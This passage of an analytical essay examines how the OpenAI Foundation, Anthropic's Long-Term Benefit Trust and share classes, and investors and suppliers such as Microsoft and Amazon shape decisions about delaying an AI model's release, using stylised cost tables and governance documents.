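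The Foundation itself gains when OpenAI grows. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, considers the settlement stronger than the earlier proposals, but she told Stokel-Walker, when discussing the shared directors, that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

A small delay shouldn't trouble the Foundation, because its 26 percent share of a loss of 5 is 1.3, compared with 500 of harm averted. A long delay is a harder decision. CBS News put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in May 2026, and a 10 percent fall would cost the Foundation about $22 billion. In March, the Foundation announced that it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. At that rate, the loss would equal more than twenty years of grants. Even a director who had never made money from OpenAI might think that spending this money on curing diseases would do more good than the delay.

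The mission-only rule should discourage that reasoning, because it excludes stockholders' financial interests and the Foundation is a stockholder. But grants also serve the mission, so a determined director could get around the rule as before. OpenAI could reduce the problem by having the Foundation gradually sell shares and hold other investments, although this would make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors.

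Christiano's appointment gives the Foundation a second director who has no duties to the company's shareholders, and he has expertise in AI risk. It came about six weeks before the memorandum's deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, which is true of the number of such directors. But one expert can matter in a group of eleven if the others lack the background to question what managers tell them.

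The Foundation also needs people to oversee the company between meetings. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to this, and it had no chief executive. At the Musk trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If the Foundation's directors share that view, they may rarely question the company's judgement, even though they have the authority to overrule it.

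### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI had planned to sell shares to the public in 2026. In June, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. In early November, when asked whether OpenAI would be ready to go public in 2027, Brockman answered "I think so" (Reuters, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027*, 2026). As of December 2026, OpenAI remains unlisted.

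Meanwhile, OpenAI has been raising money privately. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026) describes talks on a funding round of about $30 billion that could value the company at more than $1.4 trillion.

A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's power to appoint directors, but Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract will both survive. The contract is the greater worry, because outsiders have never seen it and don't know what could end it. Bracy's coalition has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to delay the IPO until OpenAI fully discloses its governance risks. Investors also have reason to want this disclosure, because OpenAI's board must sometimes ignore their financial interests.

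### How foundation-owned companies have fared in Denmark

In Denmark, foundations have controlled large companies for generations, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed at least as well as other listed companies. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and tended to survive longer.

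These results are evidence against the worry that a company will decay if nobody in charge of it can keep the profits. They are weaker evidence that foundations cause success, because founders often donated companies that were already doing well. Many Danish foundations also exist partly to preserve the company they own, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's purpose could in principle require it to hold OpenAI back.

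A foundation can control a company while owning only about a quarter of its equity. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds roughly 28 percent of Novo Nordisk's share capital but about 77 percent of the votes. In October 2025 the company's chair and six other directors announced that they would leave after failing to agree with the foundation on changes to the board. The foundation thought the board had reacted too slowly to changes in the American market for obesity drugs. A foundation with a stake like OpenAI's can therefore replace most of a board, though the Novo Nordisk Foundation did so to improve the business.

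Separate boards may help a foundation judge its company properly. Hansmann and Thomsen (2021), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, studied more than a hundred Danish companies and found that they did better financially when there was more "managerial distance" between the foundation and the company, for instance because fewer people served on both boards. They think this distance helps the foundation's directors assess the company objectively, as an outside owner would. They measured profitability, but a foundation that has to decide whether its company's product is safe probably needs objectivity at least as much. Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors are also on the company's board, so there is very little distance between the two.

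## How does Anthropic divide power between a trust, founders, employees and investors?

The people who choose most of Anthropic's directors are more separate from the company than their counterparts at OpenAI. Trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic elect four of its seven directors. But the trustees share power with the founders, who decide general shareholder votes, and with employees, who vote on a few special matters. Public investors share in the profits but can't win a general vote that the founders oppose.

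### How the trust works

All seven founders came from OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had written most of OpenAI's charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, but shareholders could still replace any director who put other people's interests ahead of theirs, so in 2023 Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose some of the directors.

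Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who drafted the trust's design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It is a purpose trust, a form allowed in Delaware. Its trustees serve a stated aim, whereas those of an ordinary trust manage property for particular people. The aim matches the company's own, which is to both pursue profit and develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees must therefore give some weight to V in the formula V + λH, while OpenAI's directors must ignore V when they decide safety questions.

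The trust acts through Class T stock, which only it holds and which lets the trustees elect and remove directors. The stock also entitles them to advance notice of certain major steps. These include handing over a sufficiently capable AI model and transferring a majority of the shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The trustees can't veto such a step, but the directors they elect can vote against it.

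Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included Paul Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. They can ask the company for any information they reasonably need, but it may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' secrets.

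The trust gained its board seats in stages. At first it could elect one of five directors. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which Zach Stein-Perlman wrote for AI Lab Watch after obtaining the charter from Delaware in 2024, dates the second seat to July 2024 and the third to November 2024. The charter set a deadline of 24 May 2027 for the last stage, but brought it forward to eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, according to the definition quoted in a comment on the same post on the forum LessWrong.

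Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted time to correct an experimental design. Anthropic also expected that a young company would work best with simple governance and would need more checks as its effects on society grew.

### Could stockholders undo it?

Before he obtained Anthropic's charter, Stein-Perlman argued in AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders might be able to get rid of the trust if they disliked what it did. Anthropic hadn't said how large a supermajority they would need, and a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might already own enough shares. Trustees who knew this might never oppose those investors, so the threat of removal could constrain the trust even if no one carried it out.

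He also thought Anthropic's silence was a bad sign, because the company could have settled the matter by publishing a few percentages. This seems like the weakest part of his argument, since companies keep many harmless documents private.

The charter supplied the missing percentages. There were two ways to reach the required majority, and both became harder in November 2025, a year after the trust gained its third seat:

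| Votes required | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Route 1: founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Route 1: Series A preferred stock, from an early funding round | Majority | 50% |
| Route 1: other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| Route 2: all voting stock together | 75% | 85% |

Route 1 required all three groups to agree. If the seven founders held equal amounts of stock, four of them could give the founders' agreement before November 2025, but six had to agree afterwards. For Route 2, suppose shareholders A, B and C held 40, 35 and 25 percent of the voting stock. A and B could have changed the trust under the earlier rule, because together they held exactly 75 percent. Under the later rule, they would also have needed C, who favours the delay.

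Amending the charter's provisions on the trust also required the votes of 75 percent of the directors, or four on a board of five. When the trust elected only one director, the other four could have supplied those votes. Once it elected three, at least two of them had to agree. On a board of seven, an amendment would require six votes, including at least three from the trust's four directors.

The charter confirmed that stockholders could change the trust if they met a threshold, but the threshold was high, and meeting it wasn't enough to amend the charter. Stein-Perlman had also worried about a provision that lets the company and some long-standing stockholders "enforce" the trust. An independent person later told him that the provision was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trust broke its own rules, though he hadn't verified this. Morley and colleagues cite a Delaware statute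 that permits such a provision.

His suspicion about Amazon and Google also turned out to be mostly wrong about votes, since both companies now hold stock that normally has none. Any power they have over Anthropic must come mainly from something other than votes. A commenter on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had reasoned that the two companies wouldn't have invested unless they had more power than the trust, but another replied that investors often accept a real chance of losing everything if the expected return is high.

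Stein-Perlman read one clause of the charter as keeping Class T in existence until the trust agreed to convert it. He thought this "seems crazy", because stockholders would then have no way to override the trustees. Loops came to a similar conclusion about the version Anthropic filed in September 2026. It has no provision for overriding the trust, and it requires both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of stock to convert Class T.

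Loops infers that the override must be in the Trust Agreement, the contract that governs the trust, which was not public in early October. This fits the lawyers' account, which describes a stockholder supermajority as a "failsafe" that doesn't need the trustees' consent. A second unpublished contract, the Voting Agreement, could also restrict whom the trust may appoint. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge how secure the trust was from the charter alone.

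### Seats that stayed empty

The trust has been slow to use some of its powers. Anthropic planned for it to elect its first director in the autumn of 2023, but announced the choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, only in May 2024. Matheny left the trust in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and Stein-Perlman later complained that the trust had replaced neither. Another board seat was vacant. In January 2026 the trust announced a new trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, according to Anthropic (2026).

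Kreps resigned from the board in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. The trust was entitled to four of the seven seats but had filled only three: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. The other three directors were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

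Under the charter, the chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a release that summer and the other three had wanted to go ahead, Dario Amodei could have decided the matter with his extra vote. The trust therefore had no working majority for more than four months while Anthropic was preparing to go public. The trustees could have ended this by filling the vacant seat.

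An earlier charter also weakened the trust's majority. For certain matters listed in an unpublished agreement, the board needed approval from either the investors' director or 61 percent of all directors. The trust's directors held three of the five seats, or 60 percent, so they could not approve these matters alone. The clause was gone by October 2026.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic (2026) confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June, filed the public version on 26 October and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. The listing introduced a new set of shares, and the prospectus describes the holders, votes and profit rights of each class. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which covers the final prospectus, explains how the founders' share can end. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds details about Classes N and E in a close reading of the October filing.

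| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes | No conversion into another class |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | None | After too few founders remain, or if Founder LLC dissolves |
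| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None | With Class F |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the board; no general vote | None | Can outlast Class F; has its own amendment rules |

Classes F, E and T carry votes without profits, and Class N carries profits without votes. Only Class A has both.

The trust has a majority of only one seat, so that majority depends on all four of its directors. The prospectus says the trust "generally" has authority to elect them, and Mowshowitz warns that one of the four seats is "trickier" than the others.

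### One share that outvotes all the rest

Class F doesn't have a fixed number of votes. Its weight adjusts at each general vote. If the Class A shares have n votes altogether, Class F has

(0.501 / 0.499) × n ≈ 1.004n

so the single share slightly outvotes all the Class A shares combined. When Anthropic issues more Class A stock, Class F gains votes to match. Ten-vote shares don't protect founders in this way. Founders with 10 percent of a company in ten-vote shares have 52.6 percent of the votes, but if new shares cut their stake to 5 percent, their voting power falls to 34.5 percent. Anthropic's founders would keep 50.1 percent.

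The seven founders also own ordinary Class A stock, which they may vote as they like. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reproduces their holdings from the amended prospectus, which total about 1.7 billion shares, including some options and other stock awards. Each founder has between 241 and 246 million, so if the seven own about 10 percent of Anthropic, each owns roughly 1.4 percent. If all seven voted the same way, they would have at least 55 percent of the general vote.

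Inside Founder LLC, each founder has one vote, and a majority normally decides how to cast the Class F vote. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore control it. Four founders together own less than 6 percent of the company. Unlike Mark Zuckerberg at Meta or Elon Musk at SpaceX, Dario Amodei can't decide alone, and even with his sister's support he needs two more founders. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, has no vote in Founder LLC.

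If the founders can't form a majority, Class F votes generally split in the same proportion as Class A votes, which leaves the decision to ordinary shareholders. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split three against three over a merger, while Class A holders vote 60 to 40 in favour. Class F then also splits 60 to 40, and the merger gets 60 percent of the whole vote.

The same 50.1 percent determines who fills the three board seats that the trust doesn't control. Public shareholders can't elect anyone to the board without the founders' support, even if they all vote together.

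The trust's power to elect most of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors. KSL reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on the board's nominating and governance committee, so the trust's control has indirectly given her more say over nominations.

### Who can overrule the trust?

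The founders cannot replace the trust's four directors by ordinary vote, because Class F doesn't count in those elections. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly. But boards appoint and dismiss chief executives, and the trust's directors are a majority of a full board, so they could normally replace him if all four agreed.

In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he said it could not. That answer was easier to defend then than it would be now, because Anthropic had not announced any director elected by the trust, and one seat on a board of five would not have been enough to dismiss a chief executive.

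Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. On this reading, the founders would need the employees' support but not the trustees'. This would explain why Anthropic created Class E, which votes only on limited matters. It also fits Libnanews' report that Class T has its own amendment rules and that some decisions inside Founder LLC require more than a simple majority.

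It would also mean that the override now serves different people. In 2023 Morley and colleagues described it as protecting stockholders' interests against the trustees, and outside investors held much of the stock whose approval it required. Now the founders and staff could use it. Investors have lost much of the power that worried Stein-Perlman, and the people who run Anthropic seem to have gained it.

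Class E votes depend almost entirely on how much stock an employee has pledged to charity. If two employees each have $10 million of stock, and one has pledged $8 million while the other has pledged nothing, the first would have nearly all of their combined votes. This gives more power to staff who have pledged most of their gains, and who are probably more willing than average to give up money to benefit people outside the company. The chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warned that employees with large stakes would push AI developers towards profit, and Class E looks like a sensible response to that risk.

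Still, employees can be wrong about a release without being greedy. They may trust colleagues too much or believe the mission requires Anthropic to stay ahead of competitors. If Mowshowitz is right, a staff revolt like the one that brought Altman back to OpenAI could succeed at Anthropic through a formal vote, provided the founders joined it.

The founders would probably find it harder to change the company's legal purpose than to win a general vote. They could supply the shareholder majority that Delaware requires for dropping public benefit status, but the board must also agree, and the three directors the founders elect would need the support of at least one of the trust's directors. KSL adds that even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired Class T, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

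Anthropic has changed the wording of its stated purpose once. Willison (2026) found that the company promised in its 2021 charter to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. The new wording isn't obviously weaker, and it better suits a company worried about catastrophic risks.

### What happens when the founders leave

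Class F starts to expire once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. After another 450 days, the company takes back the share without paying for it. Five of the seven founders would have to leave to trigger this, and the process would take about a year and a half from the fifth departure.

Until then, each departure gives the remaining founders more power. Control takes four votes when there are seven members but only two when there are three, and those two would own about 3 percent of the company at current holdings. If Dario and Daniela Amodei were among the last three, they could decide most general votes alone. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and thinks Class F will still exist well after the time when Anthropic expects AI to transform the world.

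Once Class F ceases to exist, so does Class E, and founders and employees lose the votes they could have used to overrule the trust. If Class T still exists then, the trust would therefore be much stronger than it is today. It would still elect most of the directors, and Class A shareholders would elect the rest.

The board's staggered three-year terms also begin at that point. If the trust still elected four directors, a hostile investor who bought every Class A share could win at most three seats, whether or not terms were staggered. Staggered terms would matter most if the trust no longer existed. The seven directors would divide into groups of two, two and three, so winning a majority would take two annual elections. By default, Delaware law also prevents shareholders from removing directors on a staggered board without cause. Together, these rules would delay a takeover by at least a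 year, but a buyer willing to wait could still gain control.

### Pledges and the public benefit fund

The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's leaders, including both Amodeis, have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity. This reduces what they would personally lose by being cautious. If the example's figures are in millions, the delay costs a founder with 1.4 percent of the stock about $70,000. If he gives away 80 percent of his shares, he loses $14,000 of that and his charities lose the other $56,000.

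Either loss from a small delay would be trivial to someone so rich. But if a long delay cut 5 percent from a company value of $2 trillion, the same founder's stake would lose $1.4 billion, including more than $1.1 billion meant for charity. He might think that this money would save many lives. Pledges make personal greed less important, but founders still face the same temptation as the OpenAI Foundation's directors.

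Anthropic also plans to give 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. If Anthropic were valued at $2 trillion, those shares would be worth $100 billion. The fund will hold Class N shares, so it won't vote. Shares it sells to unaffiliated buyers will generally become Class A and gain votes, but Class F will grow with them and keep its 50.1 percent.

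The OpenAI Foundation receives a quarter of any increase in OpenAI's value and also chooses the directors who can slow the company down. Anthropic separates these roles by giving the financial stake to the fund and the votes for directors to the trust. The fund's managers may well want a higher share price, but they can't vote for directors who would pursue it. Trustees deciding whether to delay a release don't have to consider losing money for their own grants. However, the public's financial share is much smaller at Anthropic, at 5 percent compared with 26 percent at OpenAI.

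### Does this protect the mission or the founders?

The structure protects the mission well against outside investors. The bidder in Hart and Zingales's account of amoral drift would need the founders' votes and a majority of the board, including at least one director the trust had elected. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports Anthropic's warning to investors that the structure could make it harder to carry out unwanted mergers or remove directors.

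But the same barriers also block investors who want more caution. A group like the Meta shareholders who raised children's safety could win all the votes that the founders don't control and still lose. Class F protects the founders' own position, both in general votes and in elections for the other three board seats. It adds nothing to the trust's majority on the board, which existed before the listing. Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which is a claim about their character and judgement.

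Suppose the board has to decide on the delay, all seven seats are filled, and the directors vote as the people who elected them would wish. If Mowshowitz's reading is correct, these are the likely results:

| Trust | Founders | Employees with Class E votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Delay | Either | Delay, whatever public shareholders want |
| Delay | Release | Delay | Delay, because the founders can't overrule the trust alone |
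| Delay | Release | Release | Delay at first, but founders and employees can overrule the trust |
| Release | Delay | Either | The trust's directors can insist on a release, by four votes to three |

The trust matters most in the second row, where the founders want to release a model and enough employees disagree. This protection is worthwhile because founders could become less cautious as they grew richer or competition grew fiercer. But it doesn't cover the case where everyone inside Anthropic mistakenly believes a release is safe. The last row shows that a trust can also be less cautious than the founders.

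The table applies only if the decision reaches the board, which the prospectus doesn't appear to require. The board's safety and risk committee might help bring such decisions to it. KSL lists the committee's members as Narasimhan and Liddell, both apparently chosen by the trust. That gives the committee some independence from the founders, although neither man built his career in AI.

Fried and Reiter, who drew lessons about mission guardians from Ben & Jerry's, would expect this kind of arrangement to go badly. Fortune (2026) counts three examples, of which one failed spectacularly, one has already melted down once, and the third is Anthropic. Two earlier cases are very few to generalise from. Anthropic's design also differs from both, since its founders hold most of the general votes and the guardians don't have to manage the company against the founders' wishes. That should make a public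 breakdown less likely, though partly because the founders have less to fear from the trust.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Its best-known AI safety researcher, Christiano, left in 2024, and its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health. Trustees with backgrounds like Shah's can probably recognise dishonesty, conflicts of interest or a chief executive who ignores his board. They would find it harder to tell whether the risk of an accident was 5 percent or 1 percent, so they could have all the votes they need and still approve a release that they would have stopped with better information.

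## How do investors and parent companies steer a developer without winning a vote?

Amazon and Google normally have no votes at Anthropic, but they supply much of its computing power and have put billions of dollars into it. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Companies in that position can influence a developer by deciding whether to invest, lend or supply again, whoever elects its board. A parent company that owns the whole developer can make the decisions itself.

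### Decisions that no contract covers

No contract can cover every event. A funding agreement can fix an amount and a date, but it could hardly list every flaw in an AI model that would justify delaying a release, and a court might be unable to check whether the model had one. Somebody has to decide the cases the contract leaves open. Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and Control* calls this power residual control rights and ties it to ownership. The owner of a data centre decides who will use it after the current contract ends, and an investor decides whether to invest again.

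Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, asked who should make the decisions a contract leaves open when an entrepreneur with no money needs an investor. The investor cares only about money, while the entrepreneur also cares about something else, such as a mission. They can't agree in advance on what the company will do, but they can agree on who will decide, and they can make that choice depend on something a court can verify, such as whether the company has repaid a loan.

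Suppose investors own all the stock of the developer in the delay example, and its managers would give up 12 to spare outsiders the expected harm of 500. When business is bad, the delay costs the company 40 instead of 10, because it runs short of money before it can sell the new model.

| | Value of the delay to investors | Value to managers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business is going well | −5 | +12 | +7 |
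| Business is going badly | −35 | +12 | −23 |

In good times, the two sides together do better with the delay. Managers should decide then, because investors would release the model and managers with no money couldn't pay them to wait. In bad times, the two sides together do better with a release, but managers in control would delay or demand at least 12 to release the model. Investors could afford to pay, but they might never fund the company if they foresaw this demand. The best arrangement therefore leaves managers in charge while the company does well and passes control to investors when it does badly. Standard debt, which Aghion and Bolton single out for its good properties, works roughly like this, because lenders gain much more say if the borrower defaults.

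A later note, *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting: a comment*, shows that the main finding on shifting control holds only under an extra condition. But Yerramilli (2011) reached a similar conclusion with a different model, in which either investors always have control or managers keep it only if the company's early results are good.

"Best" here means best for the people who sign the contract. Outsiders stand to lose 500 in both rows, but their loss affects which arrangement is best only as far as the managers care about them. An arrangement that suits investors and managers can therefore let investors decide just when a delay has become most expensive.

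Control can also shift without a contract clause that provides for it, because a developer that spends more than it earns has to raise money again. Suppose the company is worth 1,000 if it completes its next funding round and nothing if it fails, and a delay raises the probability of failure by one percentage point. That adds 10 to the expected cost of the delay, so V falls from −5 to −15 and the board needs a λ above 0.03 to choose it. A board with a λ of 0.02 would have waited if the company had plenty of cash, but now it releases the model. This can happen without anyone threatening the board, because the directors only need to guess how investors would react.

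### OpenAI's deadlines

The contract for OpenAI's October 2024 funding round provided for a shift of this kind. If OpenAI had missed its two-year deadline to restructure, the 6.6 billion dollars it raised could have become debt, making the investors creditors of a company that was losing billions. The trigger in Aghion and Bolton's model would be poor performance, but this clause depended on OpenAI's legal form, so the company could have owed the money even if it had met every sales target.

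In spring 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, attached a condition to a larger sum. It agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Together, the two conditions put $26.6 billion at risk, of which OpenAI might never receive $20 billion and might have to repay $6.6 billion.

OpenAI could not meet either condition without Microsoft's agreement. In May 2025 Engadget cited a Bloomberg report that Microsoft, which had invested nearly $14 billion, had not yet approved the plan. The other investors' deadlines strengthened Microsoft's position, because OpenAI could lose their money if the talks ran too long. But Microsoft couldn't hold out for everything it wanted, because it also had a lot to lose if OpenAI ran short of funds. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en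 un trimestre* describes almost a year of contentious negotiations before the two companies agreed in October 2025.

The investors got ordinary stock in place of capped interests. OpenAI had also planned to end nonprofit control, but kept it after the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened. SoftBank still invested the full amount, which suggests that the investors cared more about their share of the profits than about who appointed the directors. It also suggests that a developer can resist investors on an issue when a public official is ready to sue over it, because investors know that the managers can't give way.

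### What Microsoft gave up and what it kept

Microsoft has influenced OpenAI mainly through contracts covering models, revenue and computing power. For years, these contracts had an unusual exception that excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence and let the nonprofit's board decide when OpenAI had built it. The board could therefore deny OpenAI's largest investor access to the technology that worried the board most.

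This power depended on the term AGI, which nobody could define precisely. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had tied AGI to a system's ability to earn about $100 billion for early investors. A court can verify profits more easily than intelligence, but a system could become dangerous long before it earned that much.

One later agreement limited the AGI clause, and a second removed it. The table compares the arrangements that Microsoft described in January 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and that OpenAI described in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, and the API lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models.

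| | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's use of models and products | Through 2030 | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but not exclusive |
| Share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft | Through 2030 | Until AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Where OpenAI can offer its API | Azure only | Azure only, until AGI | Any cloud, with new products first on Azure |
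| Who decides whether AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, if an independent panel agrees | Irrelevant to the licence and payments |

In October 2025 OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power and gained permission to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

OpenAI won more freedom from Microsoft in April 2026 partly because it had found another rich backer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud set off the renegotiation. Windows Central's *The work we’re doing together remains ambitious* adds that Microsoft had reportedly considered legal action over a $50 billion deal between OpenAI and Amazon. In a leaked memo, OpenAI's head of revenue complained that the Microsoft partnership had made it harder to reach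 business customers. Competition between investors can thus weaken one investor's control over a developer, though this example concerns OpenAI's freedom to sell more widely rather than to release more slowly.

The end of the AGI clause has mixed effects on safety. Neither company can now gain revenue by arguing that AGI has or hasn't arrived, so OpenAI has less reason to let money influence its technical judgement. But the original clause was a rare term that reduced an investor's rights as the technology became more powerful. Microsoft's licence now continues through 2032 however capable the models become. The October agreement required "appropriate safety guardrails" for models built after AGI, but neither company has explained whether Microsoft could use a model that OpenAI's safety committee had held back.

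The revenue share puts little pressure on OpenAI to hurry. Quartz (2026), citing a source who spoke to CNBC, puts the share at 20 percent, so if a delay lost OpenAI $10 in sales, it would also pay Microsoft $2 less. AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* reports that total payments are capped at $38 billion. If both figures are right, OpenAI reaches the cap after $190 billion of revenue. If it would get there before 2030 even with a delay, Microsoft would only have to wait a little longer for its money.

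Microsoft has come to depend on OpenAI as well. It received $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the quarter that ended in September 2026, almost 11 percent of its sales, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). By then, its stake in OpenAI had fallen to 24 percent.

### Paying for computers during a pause

Amazon accepted strict limits on its power as a shareholder in Anthropic. Mint reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023, but its stake can't exceed 12 percent, its shares carry no votes, and it has no seat on the board or right to observe meetings. Amazon has much stronger rights as a supplier. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036, more than eight times what Amazon has invested, and must pay the difference if it uses less.

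Amazon has also offered up to $15 billion in financing, in stages tied to computing capacity. Mint describes these stages as milestones for Anthropic to meet. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, instead describes a loan that becomes available as Amazon delivers the capacity. This second account seems more likely because it draws on Amazon's own quarterly report, and it would give Amazon less room to withhold money over Anthropic's conduct. But Anthropic would still get the money only as it took on more of Amazon's computers.

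Before the listing, other investors had one direct way to influence Anthropic's board. Holders of voting preferred stock, which Anthropic had issued in private funding rounds, elected Yasmin Razavi as a director. Loops found that if she did not approve certain new share issues, such as those for employees' stock options, anti-dilution provisions took effect, which typically give existing investors extra shares or better terms. The board could outvote her, but that could make it more expensive to pay staff in stock. After the listing, the founders' special share gave them the deciding vote over that seat.

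The suppliers' contracts last longer than the investors' board seat. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, based on an earlier confidential prospectus, reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's planned spending either could not be canceled or was owed whether or not the company used the computers. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote.

Payments like these raise the cost of a delay because the company no longer saves money by using fewer computers. Suppose the 10 that the delay costs in the example consists of 30 in lost sales, less 20 that the company saves on computing. If it has to pay for the computing anyway, the cost rises to 30:

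| | Computing it can cancel | Computing it must pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | 30 | 30 |
| Saved on computing | 20 | 0 |
| Cost of the delay | 10 | 30 |
| Change in market value, V | −5 | −25 |
| λ needed to choose the delay | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The probability of an accident at which even a pure value maximiser would wait also rises, from 10 to 30 percent.

Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives the latest totals from Anthropic's filing of 10 November: $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. That is about $5.9 billion a month. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was just under $17 billion, so if it stopped selling Claude for three months, it would lose about that much revenue and still owe its suppliers about $17.7 billion.

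These figures overstate how firmly the contracts bind Anthropic. CNA reports that Anthropic can cancel most of its deal with xAI, then worth up to $84.5 billion, with 90 days' notice. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that published totals mix fixed commitments with potential spending. Hardly anybody proposes that Anthropic stop selling Claude altogether, and if it held back one new model, customers could keep paying for the existing ones.

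A pause in training might cost less still, at least at first. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic also says customers want more computing power than it has. It could use some of the computers from a paused training run to serve more customers or test the model whose safety was in doubt. Fixed payments push a developer to keep its computers busy, but it can do that without training a more dangerous model.

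Anthropic could also afford a short pause. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic's suppliers bought another $26 billion of stock alongside the IPO. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts Anthropic's own IPO proceeds at about $79.4 billion. Together, these amounts come to roughly $237 billion, enough to cover more than three years of commitments at the coming year's rate, before wages and other costs.

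Anthropic would probably find a pause of several years harder to afford. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year. It has to grow a great deal to pay for these deals, which would probably be hard if competitors' models improved and its own did not.

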